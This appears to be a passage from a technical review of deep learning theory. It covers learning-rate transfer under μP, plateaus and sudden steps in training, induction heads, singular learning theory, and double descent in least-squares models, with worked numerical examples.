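1. Tune the learning rate on a narrow model, called the proxy.
2. Divide the target width by the proxy's width to get a ratio r. Divide the hidden and output learning rates by r, and leave the embedding and normalization rates unchanged. Divide the spread of the initial hidden weights by √r and that of the output weights by r.
3. Train the wide model.

For example, if the best hidden-layer learning rate is 0.01 at width 256, then at width 4,096, which is 16 times as large, it becomes 0.01/16 = 0.000625. The spread of the initial weights falls by a factor of 4 in the hidden layers and 16 in the output layer. With plain gradient descent, the hidden-layer learning rate would stay at 0.01 because the gradients already shrink with width.

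### How well transfer works

Yang and colleagues tested the recipe on transformers of several widths trained on WikiText-2. Under standard scaling, which doesn't correct for width, the best learning rate fell as the models widened. Under μP, the best base rate (the rate before division by r) hardly changed. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Yang and colleagues validated transfer in models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and a later study examined it up to 10 billion. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the learning rate transfers in networks without nonlinear operations.

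Transfer can still fail abruptly. In one experiment in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025), the best learning rate under μP settled near 0.1 as the network widened, then jumped at width 8,192. This is probably because μP specifies how each layer's learning rate should change with width, but not how large the layers' rates should be relative to one another. If a different layer starts to contribute most to learning at some width, the best shared rate can change. Dividing the second layer's rate by 50 largely removed the problem and lowered the loss.

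The same kind of arithmetic gives two possible scaling factors for depth. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. If the outputs of ℓ layers are independent, their sum grows as √ℓ, so multiplying each output by 1/√ℓ keeps the sum stable. If the outputs all point in the same direction, their sum grows as ℓ, and the factor should be 1/ℓ. Both factors give a stable limit at infinite depth, but transformers scaled in the two ways learn qualitatively different solutions. Simon and colleagues consider it unsettled which limit matters more.

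### Is this a success for theory?

Hyperparameter transfer is often called the main practical success of deep learning theory. Sceptics reply that engineers could have found the same rules by experiment or from a toy model. For example, the 1/n rule for hidden layers follows from adding up n aligned changes, without any theory of infinitely wide networks.

Kalra and Barkeshli's experiments partly support the sceptics. They tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between standard scaling and μP, in models of up to about a billion parameters. Changing only the embedding's learning rate made standard scaling transfer about as well as μP, and lowering that rate in μP made training unstable. So most of the other corrections in μP seem unnecessary, at least with AdamW. But standard scaling and μP both shrink the hidden-layer learning rate as 1/n, so the experiments give no reason to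 drop that rule. They also ran each configuration with only one random seed.

Published training recipes show that developers can do without μP. DeepSeek fitted power laws for the learning rate and batch size to small runs and extrapolated them. In its fit, the best batch size becomes about 2.1 times as large when compute increases tenfold. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) sets the batch size 20% below the value given by the fitted law of Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, as a safety margin. Bergsma and colleagues, at the chip company Cerebras, use μP for the learning rate but fitted laws for weight decay and batch size. They say that μP is becoming more common in language-model training.

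Fitting such laws takes a lot of compute. Schaipp reports that one large set of runs done to fit them used nearly a million GPU hours, although his own formula recovered the same batch size law from 28% of the runs. By contrast, μP gives the exponents for width before anyone trains a model. This is a success for theory, but a narrow one, because μP doesn't give the base learning rate, the batch size or the right correction for longer training.

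### Why transfer works better than the proof guarantees

The derivation of μP assumes that width grows without limit while the number of training steps and the dataset stay fixed. It also assumes that weight changes line up fully with the activations they multiply. Real runs have far more steps than neurons per layer, and Kalra and Barkeshli cite measurements in which alignment is low early in training and never becomes complete.

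Transfer works partly because small errors in the learning rate do little harm. Near the optimum, the loss is approximately quadratic in the logarithm of the rate. If the error in that logarithm shrinks with width n as n^(−β), the extra loss it causes shrinks as n^(−2β). Transfer is then useful whenever this extra loss shrinks faster with width than the loss itself does. With β = 1, for instance, quadrupling the width cuts the error to a quarter and the extra loss to a sixteenth. Larger models also tolerate a wider range of settings, as Lourie and colleagues found.

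Convergence therefore has to be fast, and *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) stresses that proving convergence alone isn't enough. Simon and colleagues point to evidence that under μP a few statistics of the network's eigenvalues settle at modest widths and largely determine the best settings. Learning-rate warm-up also helps by moving training into flatter regions early on, which makes the difference in initial output weights nearly irrelevant.

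Settings are harder to transfer when training runs longer. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, doubling the width quadruples both the parameters and the tokens, and also the steps if the batch size is fixed. In this setting, Kalra and Barkeshli found that strong weight decay removed most of the robustness to learning-rate errors, which no longer became less harmful as models widened. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which transfer worked mainly early in training and lasted longer only when weight decay was adjusted.

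Bergsma and colleagues fitted a law for that adjustment, in which the best value of B/(ηλD) is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of tokens per parameter. Training on four times as many tokens per parameter should therefore halve the best value. The law held for a run with about 1,000 times the compute of one of the small runs, but no one has yet derived its exponent.

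## The order in which networks learn, and sudden steps during training

Loss usually falls smoothly during a large training run, but individual abilities often improve unevenly. A network may make no visible progress on part of its task for thousands of steps and then master it quickly. Different networks also tend to learn abilities in a similar order. Both effects appear even in a two-layer network with no nonlinear operations, which is simple enough for theorists to calculate its whole learning curve.

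### Plateaus and steps in a linear network

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one table of weights after another. A single table could compute the same functions, but it would learn them differently. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the two-layer case by splitting the task into modes. Each mode links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs. Its strength, s, measures how strongly the two patterns are correlated in the data, and is a singular value of the correlation matrix between inputs and outputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the initial weights are suitably aligned, the network learns each mode independently of the others.

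For one mode, the problem reduces to two weights, a and b, whose product u = ab should reach s. The loss is (s − ab)²/2. With very small steps, a changes at the rate b(s − u) and b at the rate a(s − u). If the two weights start out equal, then

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor (s − u) slows learning near the end, as in any gradient descent. The factor u slows it at the start, because while both weights are close to zero, changing one of them hardly affects their product. So u first grows exponentially from a tiny value, rises fastest at s/2 and then levels off, which gives an S-shaped curve. The time it takes to get from u₀ to u is

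t = (1/2s) · ln[ u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u)) ]

From a start of 0.001, two modes with strengths 3 and 1 reach 10%, 50% and 90% of their final values at these times:

| Strength | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |

The network has almost finished learning the strong mode before the weak one becomes visible. The combined loss starts at 5, drops to about 0.5, and stays near that level before it falls to zero. With a starting value of 0.000001, the halfway times are 2.49 for the strong mode and 6.91 for the weak one, but the rise from 10% to 90% takes exactly as long as before. Smaller initial weights therefore make the steps look more sudden compared with the plateaus. The learning rule and the data don't change when a step begins.

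With only one table of weights, the equation is du/dt = s − u. Both modes then reach half their final value at about t = 0.69, with no plateau.

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) applied the solution to data about living things. In one example, the network has to predict properties such as "can move" and "can fly" for a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The distinction between animals and plants accounts for more of the data than the distinction between birds and fish, so the network learns it first. Its output for "salmon can fly" rises while it treats the salmon and the canary alike, then falls as it learns to tell them apart. A one-layer network never makes this kind of temporary error.

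The 2013 paper also trained a network with nonlinear units on a similar task, and its modes followed nearly the same curves. Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task. Simon and colleagues say that smaller initial weights, more layers, noisier mini-batches and a penalty on the size of the weights all strengthen the tendency to learn strong modes first.

### Orders found in nonlinear networks

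Simplicity bias is the general name for a tendency to learn simpler patterns first, but researchers have measured simplicity in several ways.

Networks usually fit the low-frequency parts of a target function, which change slowly as the input changes, before the high-frequency parts. The clearest explanation comes from lazy training, where the error splits into patterns, the eigenvectors of the neural tangent kernel, and each shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. Slowly varying patterns generally have the largest eigenvalues, so their error shrinks fastest. A pattern with a hundred times the eigenvalue of another needs a hundredth of the steps to shrink by the same factor. The error in each pattern falls without plateaus, so a fixed order of learning doesn't have to produce sudden steps.

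A second measure is the complexity of the statistics that a network relies on. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) found that image classifiers first rely on the average image of each class, then on covariances (which pixels tend to vary together), and only later on more complex statistics. Belrose and colleagues (2024) tested this with artificial images that matched real ones only in their simpler statistics. Networks classified these images well early in training but lost the ability later. When the researchers edited images of one class to have the simple statistics of another, networks early in training assigned the edited images to the other class.

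Language models show a similar progression. Chang and Bergen found that the models first predict words according to overall frequency, then according to which word usually follows the previous one. Michaelov and colleagues (2025) found that this progression continues to longer word sequences and holds across several architectures and model sizes. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence that language models represent syntax before meaning.

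The frequency order and the statistical order are distinct. For example, two classes can have the same average image and differ only in their covariances. The boundary between them can be a smooth, low-frequency curve, but no network could find it from the averages. The statistical order is much more closely related to the word-sequence order. Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of short token sequences correspond to the low-order statistics of the tokens' embeddings.

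The order in which networks learn word sequences may depend as much on the data as on the network. Any method that estimates word statistics from a growing sample will get reliable counts for single words first, then for pairs, then for triples, a fact that Cagnetta and colleagues' theory of the data exponent also relies on. A synthetic experiment by Edelman and colleagues, described in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), makes this explanation less likely to be complete. The sequences used only two to eight distinct symbols, and the rules for which symbol follows which kept changing, so a network had to work them out from each sequence. The network still went through a phase of counting single symbols before it used pairs.

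The order can also change. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports experiments on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. When training discouraged one kind of internal structure, the model improved first on the longest word sequences and then on shorter ones. Ordinary BERT seemed to improve on all of them at once, but the saved checkpoints may have been too far apart to show an order.

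### Induction heads

The best-studied sudden step in language models is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on random token sequences that are repeated once. At each token in the repeat, the head attends to the token that came next the first time and makes the model more likely to predict that token again.

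Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later another "D". Two heads in different layers work together to continue it:

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer copies in information about the previous token. The position of "urs" now carries the information "the token before me was D".
2. At the second "D", the induction head in a later layer attends to positions that carry this information. It finds the earlier "urs".
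3. It copies "urs" to the output, which raises the probability that the model gives to "urs" as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. It needs two layers in a standard transformer, because the first head must finish before the second can use its output.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve predictions, as the difference between the average loss at the 50th and the 500th token. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump there. Neither change occurred in the one-layer model.

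The models' predictions changed as one would expect from the mechanism. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, they got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name recurred. They also got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Two changes that occur together may still have a common cause. For example, the model might at that moment learn to combine heads across layers in general, which would help with many other things too. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head could blend the information used to find one token with that of the token before it, so the first head was no longer needed for this step. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This is fairly strong evidence that the timing of in-context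 learning depends on when the mechanism can form, at least in small models.

Removing the induction heads from small trained models made only of attention layers eliminated almost all of the measured in-context learning. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment on a synthetic prediction task. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that such experiments show that a finished model needs these heads, which is a weaker claim than that their formation caused the ability to develop.

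### Are they the source of in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They described their evidence for this as only correlational. They did not test removing the heads from their largest models, and they had only about 15 checkpoints of each model.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that a different set of heads, which they call function vector heads, is mainly responsible for few-shot learning, where a prompt contains a few solved examples of a task. Their output encodes which task the examples illustrate. Many of them were induction heads earlier in training. The two findings partly concern different abilities, since Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model generally benefits from having more text in its context. A head that copies repeated names can lower the average loss a great deal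 without helping a model infer a task.

In-context learning can also disappear later in training. Singh and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a synthetic task that a network could solve either by using examples in the prompt or by storing the answers in its weights. The networks first used the examples, but with much longer training they came to rely on stored answers, even as the loss kept falling. The result may depend on the task, because ordinary text always contains new names and facts that no stored answer covers.

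Even when the ability remains, the heads behind it may change. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined three open models with about a billion active parameters each. An induction circuit appeared within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. Of all the heads in either this circuit or the final one, about a third were in both. If the two circuits were the same size, they would share half their heads. Some early heads became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token whatever it is, and removing them no longer mattered. Others changed their attention pattern but were still needed, so Xu's screening test missed part of the working circuit.

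### What sets the timing

Aoyama and colleagues trained many small models to find out when induction heads form, and fitted the number of training steps as

steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in a sequence. Model size made no significant difference. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 390 steps, but 820 million tokens. Larger batches therefore bring induction heads earlier in steps and later in tokens.

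This formula doesn't fit all of Xu's results. OLMo 1B trained on about 2 million tokens per step, so the formula predicts that induction heads appear within the first billion tokens. Xu first finds the circuit at 23 billion tokens, but not at the earlier checkpoints at 2 and 10 billion. Aoyama and colleagues look for the first bend in the curve of a head's score, whereas Xu requires a head's attention to the right token to be at least 50 times a baseline. The formula may therefore predict when the heads start to form, long before they meet Xu's stricter test.

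When Aoyama and colleagues reduced the share of passages with repeated word pairs, the heads began to form at about the same time but were weaker. With few enough repeats, they did not form at all. They also did not form when sequences had 16 tokens or fewer.

Longer sequences have the opposite effect in a simpler setting. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved for a minimal task that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. The results may conflict because a longer sequence of natural text contains more repeated pairs to learn from, while a longer sequence in an artificial task may mostly add irrelevant tokens. Muşat and colleagues also found that movement along only three directions in the space of weights accounted for the head's emergence, so the process may be almost as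 simple as learning in the linear network.

If the step is the visible end of slow growth, the data seen just before it should not be special. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) supports this. The training examples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly over training. Examples from early or late in the run worked as well as any others when moved into the window where the heads emerged. The heads kept developing even when 95% of the examples in that window were masked. We would expect this from the equation for the linear network, since u is already growing exponentially during the plateau.

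### Changing the timing on purpose

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* studies another step, in which some of BERT's attention heads start linking grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. This structure forms in a brief window of training, as the loss drops steeply, and BERT's scores on grammar tests improve afterwards. To test whether the structure causes the improvement, the researchers added a term to the loss that penalized the structure. Without it, BERT did not develop normal grammatical abilities. It learned another strategy, and its loss then fell much more gradually.

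Penalizing the grammatical structure briefly, early in training, gave a better model than ordinary training did. The structure apparently competes with other useful patterns, and delaying it gives them time to develop. This matters for steering training because the same intervention can help or harm depending on how long it lasts. The intervention is less reliable as a test of cause and effect, because a penalty on attention patterns changes the gradient for every weight that influences them and may suppress other things along with the intended structure.

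### Steps hidden in a smooth curve

Most abilities affect too few tokens to visibly change the average loss. Sudden steps that happen at different times also average into a smooth curve, as in the skills model of Michaud and colleagues. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) searched for individual steps without choosing the skills in advance.

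They split the loss in two ways at once: by example, and by direction in the space of weights. If training moves the weights by Δθ between two checkpoints, the part of the change in example x's loss that belongs to direction b is approximately

(∇L(x) · b) × (Δθ · b)

plus a correction for curvature. For the directions, they used those in which the loss curved most at successive checkpoints, and they discarded directions along which the average loss did not fall overall, since these mostly reflect oscillation. They then grouped examples whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

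Their first test was a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some answers require carrying a 1 from one column to the next. When they grouped output digits by their ordinary loss curves, carries made up at most 51% of any group. With the new method, carries made up 97% of the best group. The new method also found more late learning: 36% of its groups improved most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened, compared with none of the groups from the ordinary curves. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the method produces a separate set of groups for every direction, and the best of many groups will look better partly by chance.

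They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. For 22 of the 26 directions they kept, at least one group had a simple grammatical description, such as tokens that follow a comma. Some groups improved suddenly while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. These models have only three layers, and the method needs frequent checkpoints and compute-heavy curvature calculations, so it is unclear how many such steps a large model goes through. A grammatical label is also weak evidence that the model has learned a skill. Finding the weights responsible and showing that removing them affects only those tokens would be much stronger evidence.

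### Singular learning theory

Kangaslahti and colleagues mention singular learning theory as one reason to expect sudden steps. Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function, so that the loss is not a simple bowl around its minimum. The theory is Bayesian. It starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities on n training examples. The probability that ends up in a given region of weights is proportional to e^(−F), where

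F ≈ n · L + λ · ln n

L is the lowest loss in the region, and λ is the region's local learning coefficient. A region can have high probability because it fits the data well (low L) or because it is degenerate (low λ), meaning that many nearby settings of the weights do almost equally well.

Formally, λ is defined by the volume of settings near the minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum loss. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks as ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. In an ordinary bowl with d dimensions, λ is d/2. For the two-weight network with loss (s − ab)²/2, the minimum is a whole curve, ab = s. The settings with loss below ε form a strip around the curve whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1. λ can also differ between minima with the same Hessian. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero curvature at w = 0, but their values of λ are 1/4 and 1/6.

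The balance between the two terms shifts as the amount of data grows. Suppose one region has a loss of 2.010 and a coefficient of 5, and another has a loss of 2.005 and a coefficient of 20. With 10,000 examples, the second region gains 50 from its better fit but loses 138 from its higher coefficient, so the first region has nearly all of the probability. With 100,000 examples, the second gains 500 and loses 173, so it has nearly all of the probability instead. The switch happens at about 31,000 examples. On this account, learning moves in steps from simple, less accurate solutions to complex, more accurate ones.

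Nobody can compute λ exactly for a transformer, so researchers estimate it. They move the weights randomly around a checkpoint, with a penalty for moving far from it, and measure how much the loss rises on average. The estimate is this average rise multiplied by n/ln n, where n is the number of examples. With a million examples, an average rise of 0.001 nats gives an estimate of about 72.

Hoogland and colleagues (2024) applied this to a two-layer language model made only of attention layers, and to small transformers trained on regression problems. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimated coefficient levelled off, and separately examined what the models had learned. In the language model, the stages roughly matched when it learned word pairs, then longer sequences, then the two parts of the induction mechanism. The coefficient mostly rose while the loss fell, as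 the theory predicts, but the coefficient also fell in some stages.

The match is interesting because the estimate uses no information about attention heads or word sequences, but it is a weak test of the theory. A lower coefficient at the same loss also reduces F, so either a rise or a fall in the coefficient can fit the theory. Only a rise in both loss and coefficient would clearly count against it. The estimates also depend on how far the weights can move. The definition of λ requires a local minimum, and a checkpoint in the middle of training is usually not at one. In the linear network, for example, the plateaus lie near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions.

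The more basic objection is that gradient descent does not sample from a Bayesian posterior. The number of examples n is different from the number of training steps, and the posterior does not depend on where training started. In the linear network, smaller initial weights delay every sudden step in learning, even though the data and possible solutions are the same. A theory of the posterior cannot predict that delay. It could still explain which solutions training passes through, and in what order, if someone showed that gradient descent follows the same trade-off between fit and degeneracy. This could be tested by training the same small transformer from initial weights of different sizes. If the theory is right about the order, the stages should keep their order and their estimated coefficients even when their timing changes.

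## Double descent

When networks train on a limited dataset for many passes, their error on new data may fall, rise to a peak and then fall again as model size increases. This pattern is called double descent. The first fall and the rise form the classical U-shaped curve. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit every training example. Beyond the threshold, larger models do better again, sometimes better than any model below it.

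### Model size

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named the pattern in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. In one experiment, they classified handwritten digits with a network whose first layer kept its random starting values, so training fitted only the output weights. When many settings of these weights fitted the training data perfectly, they chose the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. With 10,000 training images, the test error peaked at 10,000 random features (the first layer's outputs), where the model could not classify new digits at all. With many more features, the error fell below the lowest value it had reached before the peak.

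They also trained all the weights of a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. Here the peak came at about 40,000 parameters (50 hidden units), because the network has ten outputs and has to match all ten for each of the 4,000 images.

Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to smaller weights. A larger model can fit the same data in more ways, so the smallest weights that fit the data are smaller and the fitted curve is smoother. When they fitted ten data points with a single input variable, a scaled measure of the weights' size fell from about 695 with 40 random features to 159 with 4,000.

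In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the pattern in more modern networks. They trained ResNet18, a standard image network, at many widths for 4,000 epochs, both with correct labels and with a fraction of the training labels made randomly wrong. On CIFAR-10, the test error only levelled off near the threshold with correct labels, but rose to a peak with label noise. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it peaked even with correct labels, and so did the test loss of transformers trained to translate. More label noise, more training examples and data augmentation all make a training set harder to fit, and all three moved the peak to larger models, so the number of parameters alone cannot determine where the peak lies.

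To cover all these cases, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches roughly zero training error. They expect unusual behaviour when this number is close to the size of the training set.

### Training time and amount of data

Longer training lets a network fit more examples, so a single network can cross the threshold during training. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the test error of wide ResNets fell, rose and fell again. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the data, it fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. In small ones it only fell. In these image experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues saw a second descent during training only with label noise. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (de Mello Koch and Ghosh, 2025) found that it can also occur without label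 noise in small transformers that learn modular division, where it coincides with grokking, the subject of the next section.

More data can also make a model worse. Extra examples raise the threshold, so a model that was well above it may end up at the peak. For some sizes of translation transformer, training on 18,000 sentences gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000. For some image networks near the threshold, four times as much data made no difference.

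Effective model complexity describes where the peak lies but is less useful for predicting it, because measuring it requires training the model on datasets of different sizes. Nakkiran and colleagues chose 10% as their cutoff for "roughly zero" training error by rule of thumb. They don't specify how wide the critical range is, and their hypothesis allows test error to rise or fall within it. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why a model that can only just fit its training data should have such high test error.

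Linear models can explain double descent, and physicists had seen the peak in these models long before the phenomenon had a name. Wilson traces it to a 1989 paper by Opper and colleagues. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) also cites work from that year on the pseudo-inverse, the matrix formula that gives the smallest weights that fit the data. Later researchers compared the threshold where the peak occurs to jamming, in which loosely packed particles suddenly lock into a rigid mass. The peak is easy to miss because finding it can take closely spaced model sizes and specific experimental settings, as *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* points out.

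### The peak in least squares

Suppose that each of n training examples has d features, drawn independently from a bell curve with variance 1. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the features, with true weights w, plus noise ε with variance v. Let X be the n × d table of features and y the list of answers. Below the threshold, least squares gives

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = w + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

The last term is the damage done by noise. Its expected squared effect on a new example is v times the sum of the diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹. For features of this kind, each of the d diagonal entries averages 1/(n − d − 1), so

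noise error = v · d/(n − d − 1), for d < n − 1

Above the threshold, infinitely many weight settings fit the data exactly. The one with the smallest sum of squares is ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, and the same calculation with n and d exchanged gives

noise error = v · n/(d − n − 1), for d > n + 1

There is also a bias. The n examples reveal only n of the d directions in the space of weights, and the smallest-weight fit assumes that the true weights are zero in all the others. If s is the sum of the squared true weights, the fit misses on average

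bias² = s · (1 − n/d), for d > n

Below the threshold the bias is zero, because this model contains every relevant feature. With n = 100, v = 1 and s = 4, the errors beyond the unavoidable noise are:

| Features d | Noise error | Bias² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 98 | 98.0 | 0 | 98.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.36 | 11.5 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 3.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 3.60 | 3.71 |

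From 99 to 101 features, the expected error is infinite. The model with 1,000 features has the lowest noise error, but it misses 90% of the signal, and its total error is barely below 4, the error from always predicting zero. A large model can therefore be past the peak and still perform poorly. The comparison is somewhat artificial, because s stays fixed while d grows, which spreads the same signal over more weights.

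The simplest case of the explosion has one example and one feature. The fitted weight is y/x, which equals w + ε/x, where w is the true weight and ε is the noise. If x is 0.01 and the noise is 0.1, the weight is wrong by 10. With 98 features and 100 examples, some combination of features will almost always vary very little across the training set, and the fit divides the noise by that small variation. With 50 features, every combination varies enough to avoid this. With 1,000 features, each example has so many values that they can't all be near zero, so many small weights can absorb the noise.

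The same formulas show how more data can increase the error, as *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes. With d fixed at 100, raising n from 50 to 90 reduces the squared bias from 2 to 0.4 but increases the noise error from 1.02 to 10, so the total error rises from about 3 to 10.4.

A relevant feature that the model lacks acts like extra noise, and the fit magnifies it in the same way. This could be why a peak can appear even when the labels are correct. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise treat label noise as a stand-in for a mismatch between the model and the data.

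### Benign overfitting

A model overfits benignly when it fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well on new data. The table has no such case, because all its features are equally strong. Suppose instead that there are still only 100 examples, but the answer depends on 5 features with variance 1, and the model also has 10,000 irrelevant features with variance 0.0001 each.

The irrelevant features of any two examples are nearly uncorrelated, so the fit can store each example's noise in a pattern that hardly occurs in any other example. On new inputs, these patterns add an error of about v · 100/10,000, or 0.01v. Estimating the 5 useful weights adds about 0.05v. The irrelevant features also act like a mild penalty on the useful weights, shrinking them by about 1%. The model therefore fits every noisy answer exactly, but the added error on new data is only about 6% of the noise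 variance.

Wilson reports that Bartlett and colleagues analysed benign overfitting in linear regression in terms of the data's covariance. The example shows why the covariance matters: for overfitting to be benign, the signal must lie in a few strong directions, and there must be many weak directions to absorb the noise. Overfitting in neural networks is often only partly benign, as Zhang and colleagues' experiments with partly random labels showed.

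### Is the number of parameters the wrong measure?

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that in several simple models the peak comes from how researchers draw the horizontal axis. Belkin and colleagues had also reported double descent in decision trees. They added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then averaged over more and more trees. Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. Adding leaves gave a U-shaped or steadily falling error curve, and adding trees only lowered the error. The peak came exactly where Belkin and colleagues had switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier could move or remove it.

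For linear regression, Curth and colleagues prove that the smallest-weight fit is equivalent to a two-step procedure that builds n combinations of the d features without using the answers, then fits one weight to each combination. Beyond the threshold, extra features improve the combinations, but the number of fitted weights stays at n. They also define an effective number of parameters for predictions on new inputs. When they plot test error against that number, the double descent curves become U-shaped.

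The argument is convincing for trees but less so for linear regression, where nobody has to switch methods. Gradient descent started from zero finds the ordinary least-squares fit below the threshold and the smallest-weight fit above it, so a researcher who only adds features will still see the peak. Curth and colleagues also limit their claim to methods other than deep learning.

Wilson agrees that counting parameters is misleading, but his explanation covers neural networks too. He recommends a flexible model with a soft inductive bias, meaning a preference for some solutions over others that doesn't rule any out. His main example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term:

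loss = data fit + Σ γ^j · w_j², with γ > 1

w_j is the weight on x^j. The model uses high powers only when the data require them. A polynomial of order 150 with this kind of penalty can describe simple data well and also fit pure noise. In another test, Wilson compared polynomials of order 2 and order 15 with a penalized polynomial of order 15. The penalized one matched or outperformed the others on three kinds of data and at every sample size.

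To connect this idea to double descent, Wilson uses effective dimensionality, which counts the directions in the space of weights that the data determine:

N_eff = Σ λ_i/(λ_i + α)

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and α is a chosen constant. With α = 1 and eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 0.1, N_eff is about 2. In a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, N_eff rose with width up to the threshold and then fell along with the test loss. Wilson's explanation is that flat solutions take up a greater share of the possible weight settings in larger models, so training is more likely to find one. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until the loss was low. The resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones.

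This account fits the least-squares calculation. Near the threshold, essentially only one solution fits the data, so a preference between solutions makes no difference. With more parameters, many solutions fit, but the preference must also suit the data. Choosing the smallest weights works well in the example with 5 strong features and badly in the table's last row. Wilson makes a similar point when he attributes a textbook's preference for medium-sized polynomials to a penalty that treats all orders alike. The evidence from effective dimensionality is weaker, because this measure comes from the Hessian and so has the same rescaling problem as sharpness. Existing theory can therefore explain why double descent is possible, but not why training gives deep networks a suitable preference.

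### Regularization and early stopping

A weight penalty prevents the division by tiny numbers that causes the peak. With one example and one feature, adding λw² to the squared error changes the fitted weight from y/x to xy/(x² + λ). For x = 0.01, noise of 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the error from noise drops from 10 to 0.01. The penalty also adds bias, because it shrinks the true weight's contribution to the fitted weight almost to zero.

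In the table's setting, the best penalty is λ = d · v/s. The standard formula for large n and d then gives total errors of about 1.4 at 90 features, 1.5 at 98 and 1.7 at 110, compared with 10, 98 and 11.5 without the penalty. The peak disappears. In neural networks, an arbitrarily chosen amount of weight decay may not remove the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues found one in an image network trained with a small, fixed weight decay. When they varied the strength of weight decay in ResNets, the test error followed a similar double descent pattern.

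Early stopping works for a related reason. Gradient descent moves slowly along directions in which the data vary little, and those are the directions that magnify noise most. With x = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent covers only about 1% of the distance to the badly wrong weight in 1,000 steps. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, early stopping usually removed the peak, and more data never hurt when they stopped training at the best moment. But ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with correct labels had a peak even with the best stopping time.

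### Averaging and the compression account

Averaging several networks also reduces the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues combined the predictions of five ResNets by vote and found the largest improvement near the threshold. But they drew the label noise separately for each network, so the vote also cancelled out some of the wrong labels.

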